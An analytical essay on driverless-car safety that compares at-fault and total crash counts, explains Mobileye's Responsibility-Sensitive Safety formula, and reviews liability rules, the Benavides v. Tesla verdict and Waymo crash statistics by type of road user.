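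The human baseline also includes crashes that no driver could have prevented, such as when a truck hits a taxi waiting at a red light, so counting them in a fleet's total is not unfair to the company, though it might object. The at-fault count is still needed because a fleet could lower its total while running stop signs. Insurers' liability claims, which some studies use to judge driverless fleets, leave out crashes in which the fleet was not at fault, as other at-fault measures do. An approval standard based only on what British policymakers call "fault accidents" would leave them out too.

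### The driver who prevents someone else's crash

The total count also reflects how well drivers avoid crashes that would have been someone else's fault, which at-fault counts leave out. Safety researchers distinguish the road user who starts a dangerous situation from the one who has to respond to it. When a driver runs a red light, a driver on the cross street may notice that the car isn't slowing and hold back. No crash happens, so nobody files a report. Human drivers do this all the time, and death rates would be higher if they didn't. A computer that followed the traffic rules but didn't respond to other people's mistakes could be at fault less often than a human and still be in more crashes.

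Koopman and Widen conclude from this that designers of automated vehicles should plan for other people to break rules in the usual ways, such as speeding, rolling through stop signs, entering a junction just after the light turns red, and crossing the street away from a crossing. The last of these played a part in the death of a woman whom an Uber test vehicle hit in 2018. Designers should also consider what happens after an emergency stop, since a vehicle stopped in a live lane may be hit by another or block an ambulance.

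Koopman would judge safety by whether the vehicle could reasonably have avoided the crash, not by who was to blame. He borrows the distinction between forced and unforced errors from tennis. If a car runs a red light and the automated vehicle had time to see it and stop, a collision is an unforced error, even if the police blame the other driver. This is a better question for engineers because the answer helps them decide what to fix. It is also harder to answer, because someone has to judge what a skilled, careful driver would have managed in the same time. The company that built the vehicle has the best data for that judgment, but also an obvious interest in the result.

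How well an automated vehicle responds to other road users' mistakes also affects who lives. A good response protects the vehicle's passengers from reckless drivers, and it protects people such as drunk pedestrians and speeding drivers from the consequences of their own mistakes. A fleet that responded poorly would kill more people who were at fault under the traffic rules, and in the statistics their deaths would look like their own fault.

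### The 94 percent figure

The NHTSA estimate that driver error contributes to 94 percent of crashes is easily mistaken for a statistic about fault. It comes from a survey in which investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 American crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash they recorded a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash likely, which is often the last failure in a chain. They assigned that reason to a driver in 94 percent of crashes. In its 2015 summary of the survey, NHTSA warned against treating the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

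People have mostly ignored the warning. Suppose a driver fails to see a man crossing an unlit six-lane road half a mile from the nearest crossing. The investigator records the driver's failure to notice him, and the statistics leave out the road's design. The figure also doesn't address the objection about innocent victims, because the driver who erred and the person who died are often different people.

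Replacing human drivers would not remove all of these errors. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, sorted the errors in the same survey by type. It estimated that automated vehicles would prevent only about a third of the crashes if their only advantages were seeing better than people and never being drunk, drowsy or ill. Many of the rest involved decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions or guessing wrongly what someone else would do. A computer can make those mistakes too if its designers prioritize getting passengers there quickly.

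### A formal model for staying out of blame

Engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, tried to define mathematically what it means for a car not to be at fault. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They concede that no vehicle can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car on a motorway with others ahead, behind and on both sides cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. But they think a car can guarantee it will never be to blame for a crash, provided "blame" is defined exactly.

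The simplest part of the model is the distance a car must keep from the one in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The response time of the car behind is ρ, and in the worst case it spends that time accelerating at a rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. The opening two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The next term is the distance it needs to stop, and the last subtracts the distance the front car takes to stop. (If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.)

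For example, suppose one car follows another, both travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph. The rear car takes half a second to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that time. It then brakes at a guaranteed rate of at least 4 metres per second squared, while the front car can brake at up to 8. The required gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the gap becomes shorter, for example because another car cuts in, the rear car must brake at the guaranteed rate or harder. Under the model, a car that always makes the prescribed response is never to blame, and if every road user did so, there would be no crashes of the kinds the model covers.

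The guarantee holds only if the assumptions behind it are true. If designers assume the front car will brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks to about 32 metres and traffic flows better, but a front car that brakes at 8 can cause a crash that was impossible under that assumption. A car passing parked vans also has to be slow enough to stop for someone who steps out, but only if that person moves no faster than the designers consider reasonable for a pedestrian, and a child on a scooter may move faster.

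Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues recognized part of this problem. Besides rules about distance, cutting in, right of way and poor visibility, their model includes a duty to avoid a crash whenever the car can do so without causing another. This is a responder's duty, so the model requires more of a car than not causing crashes. But this duty is the easiest part of the model to weaken in practice, because a company could neglect it without changing its at-fault figures.

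A vehicle built only to avoid blame would be safest for people who follow the rules. It would leave others at risk if they broke the rules or behaved in ways the designers did not allow for, such as children, people with dementia, drunk people walking home, and cyclists who ride on the wrong side of the road because the correct side has no room. Drunk pedestrians alone are enough to make this group large, and many people in it are not seriously to blame. An increase in their deaths would be a transfer of deaths, even though a company could still report that it had caused none.

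### Whom people blame

Ordinary people don't necessarily judge fault by the legal rules, and their opinions matter because they sit on juries. *Teaching Experimental Philosophy to Beginners (Part 2)* (Bauer, 2025) presents a small experiment by two master's students, Frederike Lüttich and Jule Rüterbories. They asked 420 people in Germany to imagine a car approaching a pedestrian in fog, with too little time to brake. The story had eight versions, which varied whether a computer or a human was driving, whether the car hit the pedestrian or swerved into a wall and killed the person inside, and whether the pedestrian was crossing legally or against a red light. Each participant read one version and was asked whether the car, or the driver, was morally responsible, with yes or no as the possible answers.

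More people held the human driver responsible (58 percent) than the self-driving car (44 percent). Who died made a bigger difference. When the pedestrian died, 70 percent held the car or driver responsible, compared with 34 percent when the person in the car died. Whether the pedestrian had crossed legally mattered less, with 57 percent assigning responsibility to the car or driver if she had and 46 percent if she hadn't.

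This is weak evidence that people are lenient toward automated vehicles. The study was a class project, and a yes-or-no answer can't show how much blame participants assigned. More importantly, the question was about the car itself. A participant who thinks a machine can't be morally responsible would answer no, but might still want the manufacturer to pay large damages.

When researchers ask about companies, the result can go the other way. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) gave people accounts of crashes in which the automated vehicle was not at fault. Participants still judged its maker more liable than a human driver, or the maker of a human-driven car, in the same position. The researchers suggest that an automated vehicle attracts attention, so people imagine what it might have done differently. That resembles Koopman's question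 about avoidable crashes, except that people ask it only about the automated vehicle.

People assign blame differently when a car has supervised driver assistance. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants to judge cases in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a computer shared control. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty systems, and argued that juries should not be left to set safety standards.

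### Paying the victim

An innocent victim may care less about blame than about who will pay for her treatment. The manufacturer is the obvious candidate because it designed the vehicle and can spread the cost over everyone who buys one. But Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin warn that full liability might be so heavy that companies would stop developing the vehicles, when even a 5 percent cut in deaths would save hundreds of people a year in a country the size of the United States. They conclude that states have a moral reason to limit manufacturers' liability. They would not abolish it, because companies need a motive to improve their vehicles, and they would give no protection to a manufacturer that knew of a serious defect and decided that fixing it cost too much, as they say happened with the Ford Pinto in the 1970s.

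Their case for limiting liability, like their reply to Lin, depends on no identifiable group facing a higher risk. If pedestrians did face a higher risk, then under a limit the people put in more danger would also have to accept less money.

Britain separates compensating victims from deciding who was to blame. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people hurt, including the vehicle's occupants. They do not have to prove that anyone was negligent or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or whoever else was responsible, and it is much better placed to fight that case than an injured person or a bereaved family.

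Fault still matters under the Act. An insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame, as it could after any other crash. It owes nothing to the person in charge of the vehicle if the crash happened entirely because that person carelessly let the vehicle drive itself when that was not appropriate. The victim must also show that the automated vehicle at least partly caused the crash. This is easy when the vehicle mounts the pavement, but much harder when it brakes for no reason and a motorcyclist behind falls without touching it.

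Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would spread the cost more widely. They argue that everyone who uses an automated vehicle imposes a small risk on other people, so all users together should pay for the harm, through a tax or compulsory insurance that might depend on miles travelled. They reject charging only the person whose vehicle crashed, because that person did the same as every other user and had worse luck.

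Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin support this by criticizing moral luck, the view that chance can affect how much blame someone deserves. The philosopher Thomas Nagel holds that a driver who goes a little too fast and kills a child is far more blameworthy than one who drives just as fast on an empty street, but that luck makes no such difference for a driver who did nothing wrong. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no car user is entirely faultless, since every trip puts others at some risk, and so there is no sharp line at which luck could start to matter so much. Most people do see a difference between careful driving and speeding, but someone who doubts the argument can still find a shared fund fair. It would make riders pay for the danger they create, and a pedestrian who never rides would be covered without contributing.

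### Benavides v. Tesla

The United States has no national scheme of this kind, and the best-known case so far shows what victims face without one. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's supervised driver assistance, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, was standing beside the SUV with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

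Lawyers for her estate and for Angulo argued that the car was defective because it did not prevent drivers from using Autopilot on roads like that one, had no camera to check that the driver was watching, and did not brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane. In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

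The jury set the losses at about $129 million. In Florida each party normally pays only its own share, so Tesla owed $42.6 million of that. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had already settled with the victims. Where courts divide damages in this way, an innocent person bears whatever a reckless driver can't pay, and few drivers could pay two thirds of $129 million.

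Tesla maintains that McGee was solely to blame. The Chamber of Commerce supports Tesla's appeal, arguing that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that the missing features were not standard at the time. Florida law requires courts to judge a design by the knowledge available when the product was made. The Chamber adds that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the safety features, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more phantom braking and more rear-end crashes.

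The point about braking is good because it describes a real exchange of one set of victims for another, but the argument is weaker on the other two features. Since 2017, General Motors had offered a driver-assistance system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. Tesla's advertising also made it harder to put all the blame on McGee. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. Causation remains uncertain, since a man who reaches for his phone at 62 mph might have done the same in a car without Autopilot.

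Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Much of the appeal concerns the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that there is no basis for punishing a company when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cap the punitive damages at about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

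Few such cases reach a jury. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement in this one, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025), but it has settled others, including one over a pedestrian who died in Arizona in 2023 (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). That crash led to a federal defect investigation of the company's more advanced assistance system, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). A settlement gets money to the family sooner, but it leaves no public finding about whether the driver or the system was at fault.

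### What money can and cannot repair

Before the division of fault, the Florida jury awarded $70 million for Angulo's injuries and $59 million to Benavides's parents for their suffering, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Angulo can use his share for medical care and to replace lost earnings, which may give him back some of the life he would have had. The parents' award recognises their grief, but no award can compensate Benavides herself, because she died.

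Because a person who has died cannot be compensated, courts tend to base damages for a death on the losses to other people. The death of someone who had no close family and earned little may therefore cost a manufacturer less than a survivor's spinal injury. A company that responded only to the damages it expected to pay would then have too little reason to prevent some deaths, which might well include those of poor or elderly pedestrians.

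A person who dies in a crash could benefit only from a payment she received beforehand, such as cheaper travel or a lower insurance premium. Regular passengers in automated vehicles might get both in return for whatever risk they face from the vehicles. A pedestrian who never rides in one would get neither, even if she belonged to the group whose risk had gone up.

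## Whom automated vehicles injure and kill

Different kinds of crashes tend to harm different people. When a car leaves the road at night, those killed are mostly its occupants, while a car that turns across oncoming traffic may kill a motorcyclist. Whether automation puts any group in more danger therefore depends on which crashes driverless vehicles prevent and which new ones they cause.

### Crashes that disappear and crashes that remain

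Driverless vehicles most easily prevent crashes caused by drunk or sleepy drivers, and crashes caused by speeding, because their designers normally keep them to the speed limit. Many of these crashes involve only one car, so the people saved are often the drivers and their passengers, though third parties benefit too.

The crash reports fit this expectation. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the reports that operators of automated vehicles file with NHTSA with a national sample of crashes known to the police. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large, depending on how serious a crash had to be to count. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the figure was between 0.23 and 0.46. (These are shares, so they do not reveal how often the vehicles crash per mile.)

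Other crashes remain because somebody else starts them. The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving robots, reproduces Waymo's report on one such crash in Atlanta in October 2026. A fast-moving car entered a junction, hit an SUV, continued across the road and hit a Waymo that had stopped in its own lane. Two passengers in the fast-moving car alleged serious injuries. Jang found that in crashes between vehicles travelling straight on crossing paths, the driverless vehicle had stopped by the moment of impact in 20 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for human-driven vehicles in the same position.

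Waymo also ran its software through simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had been in around Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. A company's simulation of its own product is weak evidence about the exact numbers, but one would expect the software to avoid fewer crashes when responding, because even a very good driver can't always get out of the way.

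A computer cannot stop a car in less distance than the brakes allow. People who step out when a car is too close to stop will still get hurt, many of them children or drunk adults. A quick reaction can make the impact less severe. In early 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. According to The Verge Today, the vehicle had been travelling at about 17 mph, and Waymo said it had slowed to about 6 mph when it hit the child, who had minor injuries.

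### Mistakes that human drivers seldom make

Automated vehicles also fail in situations that human drivers rarely find difficult. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) describes driverless cars that drove into flood water and through a police operation in which officers had their guns drawn. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights on December 20, 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked major junctions. The same month, Waymo issued a recall because its vehicles had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, told Zipper that about 95 percent of the situations in which automated vehicles crash or disengage are routine for humans.

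The likely victims of automated vehicles differ from those of drunk driving. An automated taxi that drives into flood water endangers its own passengers. One that passes a stopped school bus endangers children who may be crossing in front of it. If a stalled taxi holds up an ambulance, the victim may be a patient several streets away, whose death would not appear in crash records. Passengers can also cause harm. A San Francisco cyclist has sued Waymo, claiming that someone opened the door of a Waymo blocking a bike lane and that a second Waymo then hit the cyclist.

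A bad software update also affects the whole fleet at once, whereas a driver who forgets the rule about school buses endangers only the children on one route. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" on their safety statistics after a major update, because the old miles are weak evidence of how the new software drives. That may go too far, since most updates probably leave most of the driving unchanged, but a good average over several years could still hide a few bad weeks for one group of people.

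### The Tempe death and the San Francisco dragging

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, found that the vehicle's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and each change erased the movement history it needed to predict her path. Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside crossings.

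The vehicle's human supervisor was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Under traffic rules alone, Herzberg might have been given much of the fault because she had crossed where she should not have. Yet 5.6 seconds was plenty of time for the car to brake, so the driving software helped to cause this pedestrian's death.

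In the second case, on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi stopped, but its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull out of traffic. It then drove 20 feet to the kerb with the woman pinned underneath. She survived, and Zipper puts the settlement at roughly $10 million. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about what happened, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

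A human driver would probably have stayed put, since most people who have just hit someone know the person may be under the car. Cruise's engineers had designed a sensible response to a minor collision, and the software applied it to a serious one. Another driver had started the crash and injured an innocent person, and the automated vehicle added to the harm.

### Whether detection is worse for some pedestrians

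Perception errors could put some people at more risk than others. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested image-recognition models on street photographs and found them about five percentage points less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found a gap of about 7.5 points by skin tone and nearly 20 points between children and adults. The age gap is probably partly due to size, because a child fills less of the picture.

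Clothing can also affect a pedestrian's risk. In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published night-time tests of automatic emergency braking in three ordinary cars, using a dummy pedestrian. When the dummy wore reflective strips like those on a road worker's jacket, a Honda CR-V did not slow down in any trial. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one trial, so the weakness was in particular systems rather than in automatic braking generally.

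None of these experiments tested a driverless taxi. The two academic studies used camera images, whereas Waymo's vehicles also carry radar and lidar. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and depends much less on skin colour. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may find her in the next, a fraction of a second later. The experiments give a good reason to check for unequal risk, but they don't show that any fleet hits more dark-skinned pedestrians or children than human drivers do. The federal crash reports can't settle this, because they don't record a pedestrian's skin colour.

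### Waymo's record by type of road user

Most of what is known about driverless crash rates concerns Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that operators must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles anyway, but the other companies release very limited figures or none, so outsiders can't calculate reliable rates for them.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is Waymo's main peer-reviewed study and covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. Kusano and colleagues took Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and sorted them into 11 types. They built the human baseline from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures, matched to the same vehicle types, road types and locations. They counted every crash above a given severity,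 regardless of fault.

Injury crashes at junctions were 96 percent less frequent than in the baseline, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 87 to 99. According to Waymo's summary of the study, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 percent less frequent, and those that injured cyclists and motorcyclists were each 82 percent less frequent. Single-vehicle crashes, which mainly threaten a car's occupants, were 93 percent less frequent, according to an account quoted by Human Progress. The taxis did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types, although a moderate increase in a rare type could easily go undetected.

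The newest figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles, nearly five times as many. The table compares the number of crashes in which anyone was hurt with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
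| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| All types, including others | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |

Crashes that caused a serious injury or a death fell by 95 percent, from an expected 58 or so to about three.

Waymo staff did this work. Many people never report an injury crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human figures on the assumption that 32 percent of such crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63 instead of 93, and the reductions would be 89 percent for pedestrians, about 80 percent for cyclists and about 73 percent for motorcyclists. These reductions are still large, so the taxis look safer for people outside vehicles even without the adjustment.

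The count can miss injuries to those same people. Police data normally leave out a vehicle that nothing touched, so Waymo excludes crashes without contact to its own vehicle. If a Waymo taxi stops suddenly and a cyclist swerves into another car, the cyclist's injury does not count against Waymo. The human baseline leaves out such crashes too, but the comparison is fair only if driverless taxis provoke them about as often as human drivers do, which nobody has shown.

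The figures also exclude motorways. Liu points out that Waymo's vehicles have driven mostly on urban streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. The baseline is adjusted for location but not time of day, and it includes drunk and distracted drivers.

### What empty taxis do to the figures

Koopman told Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. An ordinary taxi that carried one passenger half the time would have an average of 1.5 people in it, including the driver, while a driverless taxi with the same use would have 0.5. Koopman would therefore expect a third as much harm to the people inside the driverless taxi, even if the computer drove no better than the human driver.

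Jang estimates how much empty vehicles affect the severity of driverless crashes. Among crashes above the same threshold of seriousness, 28 percent of those involving driverless vehicles injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those involving human-driven vehicles. When the driverless vehicle had an occupant, the figure was 44 percent. Empty vehicles thus accounted for about 42 percent of the difference. Jang warns that the adjustment is not exact, because occupied taxis may also drive different routes, and at different times, than empty ones.

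Empty miles affect passengers and bystanders in opposite ways. Nobody inside an empty taxi can get hurt, but the taxi can still hit a pedestrian. If half of a fleet's miles carry no one, its danger to pedestrians per mile of useful travel is twice its danger per mile driven. Under that assumption, the 93 percent reduction for pedestrians in Waymo's latest numbers would become about 85 percent. This compares the taxi with a private car that never runs empty. Taxis with human drivers also make empty trips, so the correction would be smaller in a comparison with them.

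Empty vehicles can't explain the whole improvement, because a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. They went off 95 percent less often than in the baseline.

### The insurers' comparisons

IIHS funded its own comparison, which covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported most of them to the police. Waymo's driverless vehicles were in 64 crashes that such a person would or might have reported, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. This was 68 percent below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent.

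The results for people outside vehicles are much less clear because they are based on so few crashes. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that Waymo's vehicles did better than human drivers.

| Crash involving | Waymo crashes | Ratio to the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| A cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| A motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 2.81 |

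The cyclist figure is too uncertain to show whether danger has shifted onto cyclists. Its interval is compatible with anything from a rate about 60 percent lower than the human one to a rate nearly four times as high. Teoh and colleagues counted reportable crashes of any severity, whereas Waymo counts those with injuries. They also adjusted for unreported human crashes differently, leaving out taxi crashes that people would not have reported instead of raising the human figures. Their human baseline covers whole urban areas, including suburbs that may have fewer bicycles than the centres where the taxis work. Waymo's count of nine cyclist crashes against an expected 65 is stronger evidence, although it comes from the company.

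Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), a team from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, studied insurance liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo reports 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which have newer safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Insurers have a financial interest in getting such numbers right, but Waymo was a partner in the study, so it isn't an outside check, unlike the IIHS study. The claims also have the same weakness as other at-fault counts.

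All of these studies depend on companies' accounts of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to sort these accounts and compared the results with the recorded points of contact. Based on the contact data, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way, apparently because it followed the operators' wording. Human readers may do better, but they rely on the same accounts.

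### The people who run into the taxis

The smallest improvement in Waymo's table is for rear-end crashes, and nearly all of it seems to come from the taxis running into the vehicle ahead less often. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle from behind only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every two-car rear-end crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit.

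This allows a rough estimate of how often people get hurt by running into a taxi. Human drivers would be expected to have 169 rear-end crashes, and in half of these, or about 85, someone else would run into them. If Jang's ratio holds for Waymo's 88 rear-end crashes, someone else ran into the taxi in about 78. So injuries from such crashes look about as common as under human driving. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the expected number falls to about 57, and the taxis look worse. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's vehicles 40 percent less often, but their interval just includes no difference. These results show no sign of the doubling that Koopman and Widen imagined, and no firm evidence of an improvement.

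The airbag figures show the same pattern. Waymo had 0.29 crashes per million miles in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, against 1.61 for human drivers. For airbags in the Waymo or human-driven car itself, the rates were 0.05 and 1.06, a difference of 95 percent. Subtracting these gives the rates for crashes in which an airbag went off only in another vehicle, about 0.24 and 0.55, a smaller difference of roughly 56 percent. This makes sense because in a rear-end crash, the front airbags that go off are usually those of the car behind.

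People in other vehicles have gained less from automated taxis than the taxis' own passengers have. Gains can be unequal without putting anyone in more danger than before, so this difference alone is not a transfer of deaths. Motorcyclists behind the taxis deserve the closest attention, because a rear-end crash that would only dent a car can kill a rider.

### Fatal crashes up to December 2026

By early December 2026, driverless vehicles in the United States had been in at least three fatal crashes, all involving Waymo. Zipper reports that the company was not directly responsible for either of the first two. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) gives the police account of the third.

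| Place and date | Who died | Who was responsible | Did the driverless vehicle plausibly cause the death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, January 2025 | A person in another car | The driver who ran into a queue of cars at high speed, whom police arrested | No. An empty Waymo was standing in the queue |
| Tempe, September 2025 | A motorcyclist | The rider ran into the back of a Waymo, and another driver then hit the rider and fled | Possibly in part, because the Waymo had stopped, but it was yielding to a pedestrian |
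| Dallas, August 2026 | A man whom a car had hit | Police say the car hit him first. No finding of fault is known | Probably not the main cause, though hitting the Waymo in the opposite lane may have added to his injuries |

A human driver or rider played the main part in each of these crashes, and at least two of the people killed were not enclosed in a vehicle. A simple count of deaths in crashes with driverless taxis would misleadingly make vulnerable road users look like the technology's typical victims. The San Francisco driver would almost certainly have hit that queue whatever vehicles were in it, and the Dallas pedestrian might have died in a collision with any oncoming car.

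Herzberg's death in 2018 is not in the table because the Uber vehicle had a supervisor in the driver's seat. But it remains the clearest case in which software meant to do all the driving contributed to a death.

### Deaths under supervised driver assistance

Supervised driver assistance has more recorded deaths than driverless vehicles, but these deaths provide little evidence about driverless vehicles because a human driver is still involved. Cars with driver assistance also travel at full speed on motorways, where Waymo has driven few miles.

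A recent death shows how hard it is to tell what a driving system contributed to a crash. At about 2:35 a.m. on October 22, 2026, a Tesla hit a 71-year-old man who was trying to cross Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. The 26-year-old driver said that Full Self-Driving, Tesla's supervised system, was on (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*). Police reported from dashcam footage that the car was going 70 mph, braked and steered left, but hit the man with its right front corner. At least one other vehicle then hit him and left. Officers did not cite the Tesla driver at the scene but left open the possibility of charges.

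A car at 70 mph needs about 70 metres to stop even with hard braking, and the driver or system also needs time to react. An alert human might well have killed the man too. The police description of the footage doesn't show whether the computer or the driver braked, or whether either could have braked sooner. The victim of the 2023 Arizona crash over which Tesla settled was also a pedestrian on a motorway, a 71-year-old woman. Two such cases aren't enough to establish that the system is worse than human drivers at detecting people on fast roads, especially when its mileage on those roads is unknown.

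### How many miles it takes to say anything about deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a large fleet learns about them slowly. Scanlon and colleagues put the American rate for 2024 at 1.20 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, a hair above NHTSA's later figure. Suppose that a fleet is exactly as deadly as that and that deaths happen independently. The chance that it drives m miles without a death is then:

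P(no deaths) = e^(−λm), where λ = 1.20 / 100,000,000

We can be 95 percent confident that the fleet's death rate is below the human rate only if this chance is no more than 5 percent. Setting e^(−λm) to 0.05 gives m = 3.0/λ, or about 250 million miles without a death.

That requirement applies only to a fleet with no deaths. The necessary distance rises to about 395 million miles with one death, 525 million with two and 646 million with three. Deaths that the fleet didn't cause must also count, because the human rate includes many people who died through somebody else's mistake. Waymo passed 250 million miles in the first half of 2026, but by then its vehicles had been in two fatal crashes.

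For the same reason, a calculation in Zipper's article calls for caution. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divides Waymo's 127 million miles by its two fatal crashes and gets one per 64 million miles, which looks worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million. But a crash often involves several vehicles, and the national rate spreads each death over the miles driven by all of them. Raifman's method counts the whole death against Waymo even if six other cars were in the crash.

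A fairer comparison is how often each type of vehicle is in a fatal crash. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles in Waymo's urban areas were in 4,895 such crashes over 222 billion miles away from motorways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been in about six by June 2026. If the two known crashes were the only ones, Waymo's record was better than the human one, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6 percent of the time. This narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The human figure also includes faster roads than those on which the taxis did most of their driving, so even this comparison probably favors the taxis.

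Human drivers killed about 0.21 pedestrians per 100 million miles in 2024, so to pass the same test for pedestrian deaths alone, a fleet would have to drive about 1.4 billion miles without killing a pedestrian. For cyclist deaths, the distance would be about 9 billion miles. The Verge Today reports that Waymo drives over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, the pedestrian test would take almost seven years and the cyclist test more than 40.

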